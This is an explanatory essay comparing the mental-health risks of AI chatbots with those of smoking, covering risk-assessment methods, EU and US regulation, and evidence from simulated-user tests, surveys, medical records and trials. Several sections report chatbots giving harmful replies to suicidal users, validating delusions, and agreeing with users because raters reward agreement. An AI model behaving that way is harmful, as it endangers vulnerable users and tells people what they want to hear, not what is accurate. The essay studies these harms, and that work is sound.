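In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from behaviour which risks society accepts. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits for activities ranging from hunting and skiing to the use of electric power. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. The method's weakness is that it treats any risk people live with as one they have accepted, so it would count smokers in the 1940s as having accepted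 a risk of lung cancer that nobody had told them about.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they found acceptable. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 people in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies for risk, benefit and nine qualities such as whether the risk was voluntary, familiar, controllable or dreaded. Participants thought many of the current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. They would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, but how much more also depended on the other qualities of the risk.

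In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how laypeople and experts ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous and smoking as the fourth. The experts' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths, with smoking second and nuclear power twentieth. The League members ranked nuclear power first even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried about a possible catastrophe, which a count of deaths in an average year leaves out.

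*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988) turned ideas like these into advice for managers of chemical plants. In its example, the manager of an imaginary plant has to explain to the neighbours that the plant emits a gas that causes 0.007 extra cancers a year among 3,500 people, or one a year for every 500,000 people.

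The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks the comparisons a plant manager might use by how acceptable people are likely to find them. The highest-ranked comparisons set a risk against the same risk at another time, an official standard, or someone else's estimate of it. Comparisons between different solutions to the same problem come next. Comparisons with the cost of reducing the risk, and with other causes of the same disease, rank lower. Comparisons between unrelated risks rank lowest. The classic example is telling people at a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than their drive there, or than the cigarette they smoked during the break.

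That claim may be numerically correct, but it misleads by implying that a smaller risk must be more acceptable and that people who drive or smoke have no right to object to the plant. Driving is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, unlike the neighbours' exposure to the gas.

A comparison of chatbots with cigarettes also belongs in the lowest rank. Companies could use it to reassure people, by pointing out that smoking kills many more, and campaigners could use it to alarm them. Under the manual's ranking, the best comparison would be between the same chatbot before and after a safety change. For less suitable comparisons, Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, suggests asking whether you would find the comparison useful or irritating if someone used it about a risk that concerned you.

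The ranking in Covello and colleagues' manual came from experience rather than experiments. Emilie Roth, Fischhoff and colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) by asking four groups to judge 14 of the manual's own examples. They found no correlation between these judgements and the manual's ranking. In a later note on the manual, Sandman conceded that research had not borne out all its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but stood by the advice about the worst comparisons.

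## Can the same methods measure the risk of a chatbot?

An assessor can list most of the ways a hammer might hurt someone, but nobody can list every conversation a chatbot might have. The large language model behind a chatbot chooses each word by probability, so one question can get many different answers, and according to JCOTS even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will reply. The assessor can always imagine a worse conversation. The EU rating is based on the worst scenario, so it depends heavily on when the assessor stops looking for worse ones.

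Unlike a hammer, a chatbot can also change after people start using it, because the company can alter it for every user overnight, often without an announcement. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested several chatbots in mid-2026 and warned that their findings describe only that period, because companies update the products without publishing version numbers. These updates also make repairs easier, since a company can correct every copy of its chatbot at once, while a faulty heater may stay in use for years after a recall.

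A chatbot's replies depend on what its user has written, sometimes over months if it stores earlier conversations. Despair in a person's messages can therefore affect the replies, and researchers who tested a chatbot only with calm adults would learn little about how it answers a frightened child.

Injury records are also limited. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been talking to a chatbot, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

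Chatbots are in some ways easier to assess than hammers. Testers can hold thousands of conversations with them without hurting anyone. Companies also often keep records of real conversations, so they could count much of what an outside assessor has to guess.

### A teenager in crisis, step by step

Suppose an assessor applies the EU method to a companion chatbot. In the scenario, a suicidal teenager confides in the chatbot, gets a harmful reply and dies as a result. Death is a level 4 injury, and the scenario fits within the limit of five steps.

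| Step | Evidence for its probability |
|---|---|
| 1. A teenager who uses the app becomes suicidal | Surveys of teenagers in general, not of one app's users |
| 2. The teenager tells the chatbot | A company estimate for ChatGPT users of all ages |
| 3. The chatbot gives a harmful reply | Tests with simulated users |
| 4. The reply leads to a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened | Missing |
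| 5. The attempt is fatal | Public health statistics for attempts in general |

The estimate for the second step comes from OpenAI, which estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Fraser and colleagues calculate that, with 800 million users, this is more than a million people a week. The 0.15% figure fits the scenario badly because it includes adults, concerns a general assistant, and covers one week, while the EU grid uses a probability over the product's lifetime. A chatbot's lifetime is also unclear, because the company keeps replacing the model.

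Assessors have no number for the fourth step, how often a harmful reply causes an attempt by someone who was already suicidal. The Commission could estimate the chance of a metal splinter hitting an eye from the size of an eye, but assessors have nothing comparable here. They would need to know what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, just as the Commission rated the faulty socket protector by comparing it with a bare socket. Some conversations also help people. *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), by the law professor Gaia Bernstein, cites a study in which 3% of participants reported that Replika, a companion app, had halted their suicidal thoughts. The figure is self-reported, but a fair estimate of the risk would have to subtract any deaths that chatbots prevent.

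A guess at the missing number can move the rating from the top of the scale to the bottom. Suppose, with invented figures, that the other four steps multiply to 1 in 2,000. If a harmful reply made the difference in half of the cases, the overall probability would be 1 in 4,000, a serious risk. At one case in 100, it would be 1 in 200,000, a medium risk, and at one case in 1,000, it would be 1 in 2 million, a low risk.

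### What the European rules ask for

Companies that sell in the EU cannot wait for that number. In its 2025 guidelines on the General Product Safety Regulation, the European Commission counts chatbots as products and tells companies to take precautions where they have reason to doubt a product's safety. It says the design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Before release, a company has to analyse the risks itself, paying particular attention to children and to any functions that learn or change, and it must keep the documentation for ten years. It has to notify the authorities if it learns that its product has caused a death or serious harm. The Commission does not explain how to estimate the probability of a mental injury.

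The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the inclusion of pure software questionable, given how the regulation was passed.

The rules are also hard to apply to products that users help to build. Character.AI, a companion service, hosts tens of millions of characters created by its users. Under the guidelines, a business that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, but a consumer who does so does not, so Character.AI would presumably be responsible for all of these characters. Manufacturers must also document separately any versions whose differences affect safety, which is manageable for a chair in three sizes but would be much harder for millions of characters.

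The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable after an injury. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) lists AI, other software and psychological harm among the directive's additions to the old rules. Psychological harm must be medically recognised, so distress alone is not enough. The directive also contains presumptions that make it easier for claimants to prove their case, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A family could win without anyone having completed the fourth step for teenagers in general, because the court has to decide only one teenager's case.

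In September the lawyer Lisa Baird (2026) counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law and twelve more with drafts. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after 8 December. Lawyers will probably argue about whether they cover a chatbot that its maker launched in 2022 and has rewritten many times since.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into tiers, mostly by what people use them for. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants, and requires only transparency for a third group. Fraser and colleagues explain that companion chatbots have generally fallen into this third group, so their makers mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Lawmakers left that duty in place when they postponed others this year, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,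 a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

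A poor safety test result does not move a chatbot to a different tier. The closest the Act comes to judging a chatbot by its effects is an existing ban on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social situation. The ban applies where a system distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the maker intended it. One of the Commission's examples, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users with mental disabilities.

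On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, because it had reached 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to meet extra duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks". Under the amended AI Act, regulators will also start from this assessment when they examine ChatGPT. Because the duty depends on the number of users, it doesn't apply to a small companion app, however dangerous the app is to each user.

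Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health* criticizes the AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees much of the AI Act, because it does not appear to have involved medical experts in any significant way.

### The American framework

American companies can follow a voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework defines risk much as product-safety assessors do, and gives organisations four tasks: *govern* (decide who is responsible for risks), *map* (work out who will use a system and where), *measure* (test and monitor the system) and *manage* (act on the results).

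The supplement includes users' "emotional entanglement" with AI systems among the risks to consider, but NIST lets companies choose their own tests and decide how much risk to tolerate. It also warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. A company could follow the framework carefully and still have no figure for the fourth step.

### Intended use and actual effect

The United States regulates drugs and medical devices much more strictly than information technology. Testing and approval take about nine years for a drug and seven for a device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), while companies can usually release information technology without proving anything about its effects on health.

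The FDA treats a program as a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The agency judges this *intended use* largely from what the maker claims, so two identical programs can come under different rules. The FDA can require evidence that a chatbot works safely if a company sells it as a treatment for depression, but generally not if another company sells the same chatbot as an always-available friend, even if most of its users are depressed.

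This rule makes sense because mattresses, novels and office chairs all affect health, and an agency that could regulate anything that affects health would have almost no limits. The rule also depends on a product's declared purpose, which both the company and the FDA can know before the first sale.

The FDA met the same obstacle when it tried to regulate cigarettes, because their makers did not sell them as medicine. The agency argued, partly from the companies' internal documents, that they intended nicotine to affect the body. The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA but did not decide whether a company can have such an intention without making a health claim.

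Bernstein proposes to look at impact instead of intent. Before launching a companion chatbot, its maker would have to show that the chatbot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships, even if the maker had never mentioned health. In a survey Bernstein cites, 33% of teenagers had used chatbots for personal interactions such as emotional support, friendship or intimate relationships, so companies should be able to foresee that use.

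Nobody knows a product's full impact at launch. A trial of a few weeks might reveal dangerous replies or lost sleep, but it could not establish whether a chatbot displaces friendships over a childhood. Early results from the British doctors study similarly understated the harm of lifelong smoking. Bernstein therefore wants monitoring to continue after launch, with recall as a backstop.

EU product safety law falls between the two positions. A company has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use its product, so the maker of a general assistant has to account for lonely teenagers confiding in it. However, the company makes that assessment itself, and no regulator has to approve it before launch.

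### Tests with simulated users

Testers can measure a chatbot's replies without waiting for injuries. Liao and colleagues, most of them at Singapore's media regulator, invented six people in crisis, ranging from a teenage girl to an elderly widow. A language model played each person in 20-turn conversations, as someone either thinking about suicide or planning it. The team collected 960 conversations from six products, including two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. The team tested Character.AI with three different characters.

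Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as minimising the person's distress or validating harmful beliefs, and seven protective ones, such as referring the person to a crisis service.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
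| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two best chatbots produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. With the teenage characters at the earlier stage, the companion apps averaged 10.6 instances per conversation and the general assistants 4.2. An assessor could use figures like these for the third step of the scenario.

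Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still scored about as badly as the companion apps. When the simulated users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of Grok's conversations with five or more harmful behaviours rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%. Grok is a general assistant, so the label "companion" is an imperfect guide to danger. JCOTS similarly saw no point in lawmakers distinguishing companion apps from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

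The percentages are less exact than they look. The judge could flag several behaviours in the same reply, so five instances can come from one or two replies. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the judge's verdicts on particular conversations. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.5, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge may introduce bias. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, so a real 15-year-old would have had to get past its age checks to reach the characters in the test.

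For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to write 120 variations on each case, changing the person's age, sex, income and circumstances, which gave 2,160 scenarios.

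Four language models answered simulated users whose condition worsened in stages taken from clinical research. Another model rated whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Of about 140,000 replies, it rated 37% as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as making no difference.

The 37% is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers chose only cases that had ended badly and scripted the simulated users to deteriorate. The judge also saw each reply without the preceding conversation, although the researchers criticise other tests for ignoring how harm builds up over many exchanges. The study is more useful as a source of injury scenarios. It sorts the harmful replies into 15 patterns, which gives an assessor a list based on real cases.

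Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, rates the risk of AI products with labels rather than numbers. In April 2025, working with researchers at Stanford University, it tested the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and rated such apps an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. By September 2025 it had given Meta AI the same rating, and had rated Google's Gemini "high", ChatGPT "moderate" and Claude "minimal". Parents can act on these labels, but a risk assessor cannot convert them into probabilities. The organisation also campaigns for legal limits on children's use of companion chatbots, so it has a stake in the debate that its ratings inform.

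### What a crash test would need

An obvious criticism of all these tests is that they measure what chatbots write, and a simulated teenager cannot be injured. Defenders can reply that crash tests work the same way. Engineers rate a car by driving it into a barrier with a dummy in the seat and reading the sensors, without waiting for drivers to die.

Chatbot tests have not yet been checked against harm to real people, as crash tests have. Engineers know what a crash-test dummy's readings mean because earlier researchers measured how much force human bodies can withstand. Researchers have also compared crash ratings with road deaths and found that drivers of cars with good ratings are less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars with poor ones. A suicidal person is probably safer with a chatbot that scores 10% than with one that scores 92.5%, but no study has followed real users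 to find out how much safer.

Until someone connects test scores to injuries, the tests are best for comparing chatbots under identical conditions, or the same chatbot before and after a change. Covello and colleagues recommended before-and-after comparisons, among others, to managers of chemical plants. Companies hold the conversations that could connect scores to injuries, but outside researchers cannot match those records with what later happened to the users.

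## How do the known harms of chatbots compare with those of smoking?

Nobody has estimated how many people chatbots injure or kill each year. Researchers have individual cases, some figures that companies chose to publish, several surveys, a search of Danish medical records and a few short trials, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence of cause to the strongest.

### Individual cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found that journalists reported suicidal thoughts and behaviour more often than any other harm. In at least three cases, relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed to a suicide or an attempt. Other people became delusional or paranoid after long conversations, and some went to hospital. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide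 weekly*, families from New York to Colorado have sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that their children killed themselves, tried to, or came to other harm after using its chatbots.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. In such a case, a chatbot could do harm even without encouraging suicide, if the conversation replaced one with a person who could have stepped in. But she might have told nobody without the chatbot.

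Doctors' reports contain more clinical detail, which usually includes other possible causes. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, and a week without sleep can cause hallucinations by itself. In another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

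Even a long list of cases would prove little, because chatbots have so many users. Suppose users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 deaths a year, or about 1,900 a week, even if chatbots have no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a chatbot about their despair shortly before they died. Journalists and lawyers could therefore find many distressing transcripts whether or not chatbots raise the suicide rate.

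The same problem affects reports of "AI psychosis", a phrase the press uses for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, notes that this is not an established diagnosis. It concludes that the reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot show that chatbots do so.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The company published similar estimates for two other kinds of problems. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

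| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

None of these figures is a count of injuries. The first and third rows describe people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. US government surveys find that about one adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year. The second row comes closest to an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but attachment is not in itself an injury. The rows can't be added together because OpenAI found that the groups overlap, and multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would count the same people repeatedly.

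Some of the people counted in the table may have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that a detector sensitive enough to find rare conversations also flags others wrongly. For example, suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Per million users, it would flag 700 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

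OpenAI's figures are also not enough to work out how many people get bad replies. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people a week would give 108,000, but OpenAI picked the test conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It estimated that bad replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate they had fallen from.

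Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the 2% matter more for a risk assessment, since among a million teenagers they could number nearly 20,000.

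### Surveys

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from spring 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. Of these, 32% reported symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

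The researchers pointed out that AI use could cause depression, that depressed people could turn to AI, or that something else could cause both. The results also showed no clear dose-response relation. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, whereas smoking surveys show a steady rise with heavier use.

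The best-known evidence of benefit also comes from a survey. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them, about 30 people, said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. If chatbots saved lives at close to that rate, they could easily prevent more deaths than they caused. But the survey covered only people who were still using the app, so it would have missed anyone who had died or had quit because the app upset them. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have recovered without Replika, and the same uncertainty about what would have happened without a chatbot weakens the case reports of harm.

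### Medical records and a year of Character.AI

Researchers at a Danish university hospital searched psychiatric notes on nearly 54,000 patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Such notes are a better source than the press because staff wrote them for other purposes. The search terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, two assessors agreed that the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often worsened delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes of 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

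Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is about 70 in every 100,000, but this is not the rate of injury. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed cases, and the notes cannot show how the patients would have fared without chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He thinks the evidence is already strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and wants governments to regulate chatbots.

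The best long-term study of a companion app, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used the app heavily at the end had slightly lower well-being. The study found no direct link between use at the start and well-being a year later, only an indirect one of 0.03 standard deviations through continued use. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile of well-being.

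Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link. This fits the fear that chatbots displace friends, but the researchers measured time with people and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may instead have led people to go out less. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and those who had come to serious harm may have been among them.

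### Trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant randomised trial, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups probably comes from the type of chatbot or conversation they were assigned.

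By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether the chatbot caused either change. Participants who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Most people quote this result, but the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person talked. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad week during the trial could still have made someone both lonelier and inclined to talk to the chatbot for longer.

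The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those free to talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions did better than text at first, but their advantage disappeared among people who talked for longer. Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. In a companion analysis of more than three million conversations, summarised by Perlis and colleagues, a subset of people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence, while briefer use was associated with better well-being.

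Researchers have also run trials to test for benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

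Evidence on treatment is also mixed. Perlis and colleagues mention a trial in which a chatbot trained to discuss mental health symptoms helped people. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* compared patients in London who did or did not receive the app Wysa while on a waiting list for therapy. Their depression scores changed by almost the same amount, 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it. Only 76 patients took part and 30 dropped out, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

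A four-week trial of 981 people is too small to measure deaths. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides is 0.0075, or less than one in a hundred such trials.

### A feedback loop

Clinicians have also proposed a mechanism by which a chatbot could worsen delusions. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is named after a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In this account, chatbots learn to agree with users because companies train them partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A user who suspects that colleagues are plotting gets a sympathetic answer, becomes surer of the plot and writes about it with more conviction. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, which now contains a stronger version of the belief.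 People are more vulnerable if they have few friends to contradict the idea or an illness that makes them jump to conclusions.

To test whether this could happen, the researchers set one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to play a user with some degree of paranoia and another to play the chatbot, and had them discuss a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it is weaker evidence about people, because no person took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be paranoid. Two of the researchers also reported similar patterns among their patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

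### Deaths per 100,000 users

About 42 million American adults smoked when the Surgeon General estimated that smoking caused 480,000 deaths a year. That is about 1,100 deaths a year for every 100,000 smokers, which somewhat overstates smokers' own risk because the toll includes former smokers and people exposed to secondhand smoke. Worldwide, tobacco causes about seven million deaths a year and has roughly 1.2 billion users, or about 600 deaths per 100,000 users.

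There is no such figure for chatbots. The following table is hypothetical. It assumes a billion users whose suicide rate would be 10 per 100,000 a year without chatbots, and shows how various changes in that rate would affect the number of deaths.

| Hypothetical change in users' suicide rate | Extra deaths a year per 100,000 users | Extra deaths a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | −1 | −10,000 |
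| Rises by 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Rises by 10% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Doubles | 10 | 100,000 |

If chatbots raised the suicide rate by 10%, smoking would still be about 1,100 times as deadly to each user, based on the American figure. Chatbots would have to multiply the suicide rate more than a hundredfold to be as deadly as smoking. People who kill themselves are often young and lose more years of life than the average smoker, but counting those lost years would narrow the gap only slightly.

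Ten thousand deaths a year would still be a disaster by the usual standards of product safety. The CPSC acted against corded window coverings over about 16 fatal and near-fatal strangulations a year. So chatbots could be far less dangerous to each user than cigarettes but kill more people than almost any ordinary household product.

A 10% rise would also be very hard to detect. By a standard statistical formula, researchers would need to follow about 16 million users and 16 million otherwise similar non-users for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Doll and Hill could study lung cancer with only 34,439 doctors because smoking multiplied the risk many times over.

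But the harm probably does not fall evenly on all users. Suppose instead that the same 10,000 extra deaths occurred only among the heaviest 1% of users, who would number 10 million. Their suicide rate would rise from 10 to 110 per 100,000, 11 times the usual rate. To detect this increase, researchers who could identify these users would need to follow only about 10,000 of them, and as many other people, for a year. Companies know who their heaviest users are, so such a study is feasible if they cooperate.

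### Hill's considerations

Hill's nine considerations give a fairer picture of the chatbot evidence than a single number can.

| Consideration | Evidence on chatbots and mental injury |
|---|---|
| Strength | Daily users have about 1.3 times the odds of depression, and nobody has measured a ratio for suicide or psychosis |
| Consistency | Several studies link heavy use with loneliness, while short experiments find relief from it |
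| Specificity | Reports range over delusions, mania, suicide and eating disorders, which all have many other causes |
| Timing | Chat logs can show that conversations preceded a crisis, but many of the people were already unwell |
| Dose-response | In the four-week trial, loneliness rose with time spent, but in the American survey depression did not rise steadily with frequency |
| Plausibility | The feedback loop is a reasonable mechanism, shown so far between language models |
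| Coherence | Danish notes mentioning chatbots became more common as use spread, partly because staff became more aware of them |
| Experiment | The largest trial had no group without a chatbot, and OpenAI measured its safety changes by the replies, not by injuries |
| Analogy | Social media is the nearest precedent, and researchers disagree about it |

The case against chatbots is weakest on the strength of the association. A low ratio does not rule out a cause. The 1964 committee would not call smoking a proven cause of heart disease at a ratio of 1.7, but later Surgeon General's reports did, after more evidence accumulated. However, a ratio of 1.3 from a single survey could easily come from differences between people who use AI every day and those who don't, and nobody has shown that chatbots cause depression in general. The possibility that they worsen delusions in people who are already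 psychotic has better support, from the Danish records, the case reports and the proposed mechanism, but researchers have not yet compared such patients with similar ones who do not use chatbots.

Investigators of chatbots can read chat logs, which preserve each message and its reply in order. Smoking researchers had no comparable evidence, because nobody can watch a cigarette start a tumour. A log can show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a plan to die, and whether the chatbot ever suggested calling someone, but it cannot prove what would have happened without the chatbot.

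### The social media precedent

Psychologists have argued for about a decade over a similar question, whether social media makes teenagers depressed. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this average combined television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain roughly 4% of the differences. Both sides partly used the same surveys, and part of the dispute is over whether 4% is a lot.

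Even a larger correlation would not show whether social media use or low mood comes first. Perlis and colleagues cite a few longitudinal studies in which social media use came before low mood. They also cite a pooled analysis that found no benefit from giving up social media, and two randomised trials in which the benefit was extremely small. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues had adults stop using Facebook for about six weeks, and their emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations.

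Those who blame social media have two answers. Small averages can hide severe harm to a few, as in the calculation about the heaviest 1%. And a person who gives up Instagram while their friends stay on it may miss out socially, so such experiments understate the benefit of a whole school giving it up. The second answer is weaker for chatbots, because the conversations are mostly private and a teenager who stops using one does not lose touch with friends. Trials in which some people give up chatbots should therefore be easier to interpret than the social media trials.

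### Mental injuries and real benefits

The harms of chatbots can be compared with those of smoking, even though smoke damages the body and a chatbot only produces text, because the worst cases of both involve death, whether by suicide or from lung cancer. Psychological harm can also be serious when nobody dies. A severe psychotic episode can lead someone to lose a job or a home, and EU product safety law already covers mental health.

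The objection is stronger as a point about measurement. A pathologist can identify lung cancer under a microscope, while depression surveys rely on what people report about the past two weeks. Depression is also common, unlike lung cancer, and 26% of all participants in the American survey had at least moderate symptoms. The effect of a chatbot's reply also depends on who reads it. A joke about death may amuse one user and frighten another, so researchers cannot count replies as doses the way they counted cigarettes.

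A second objection is that chatbots help people. The 1964 committee on smoking left benefits out of its assessment, but an assessment of chatbots has to include them, because a small fall in the suicide rate would outweigh a smaller rise elsewhere, though there is little evidence for either. Chatbots also comfort some lonely people, but most use has nothing to do with mental health, and nobody has measured the benefits of that use in a way that allows comparison with deaths.

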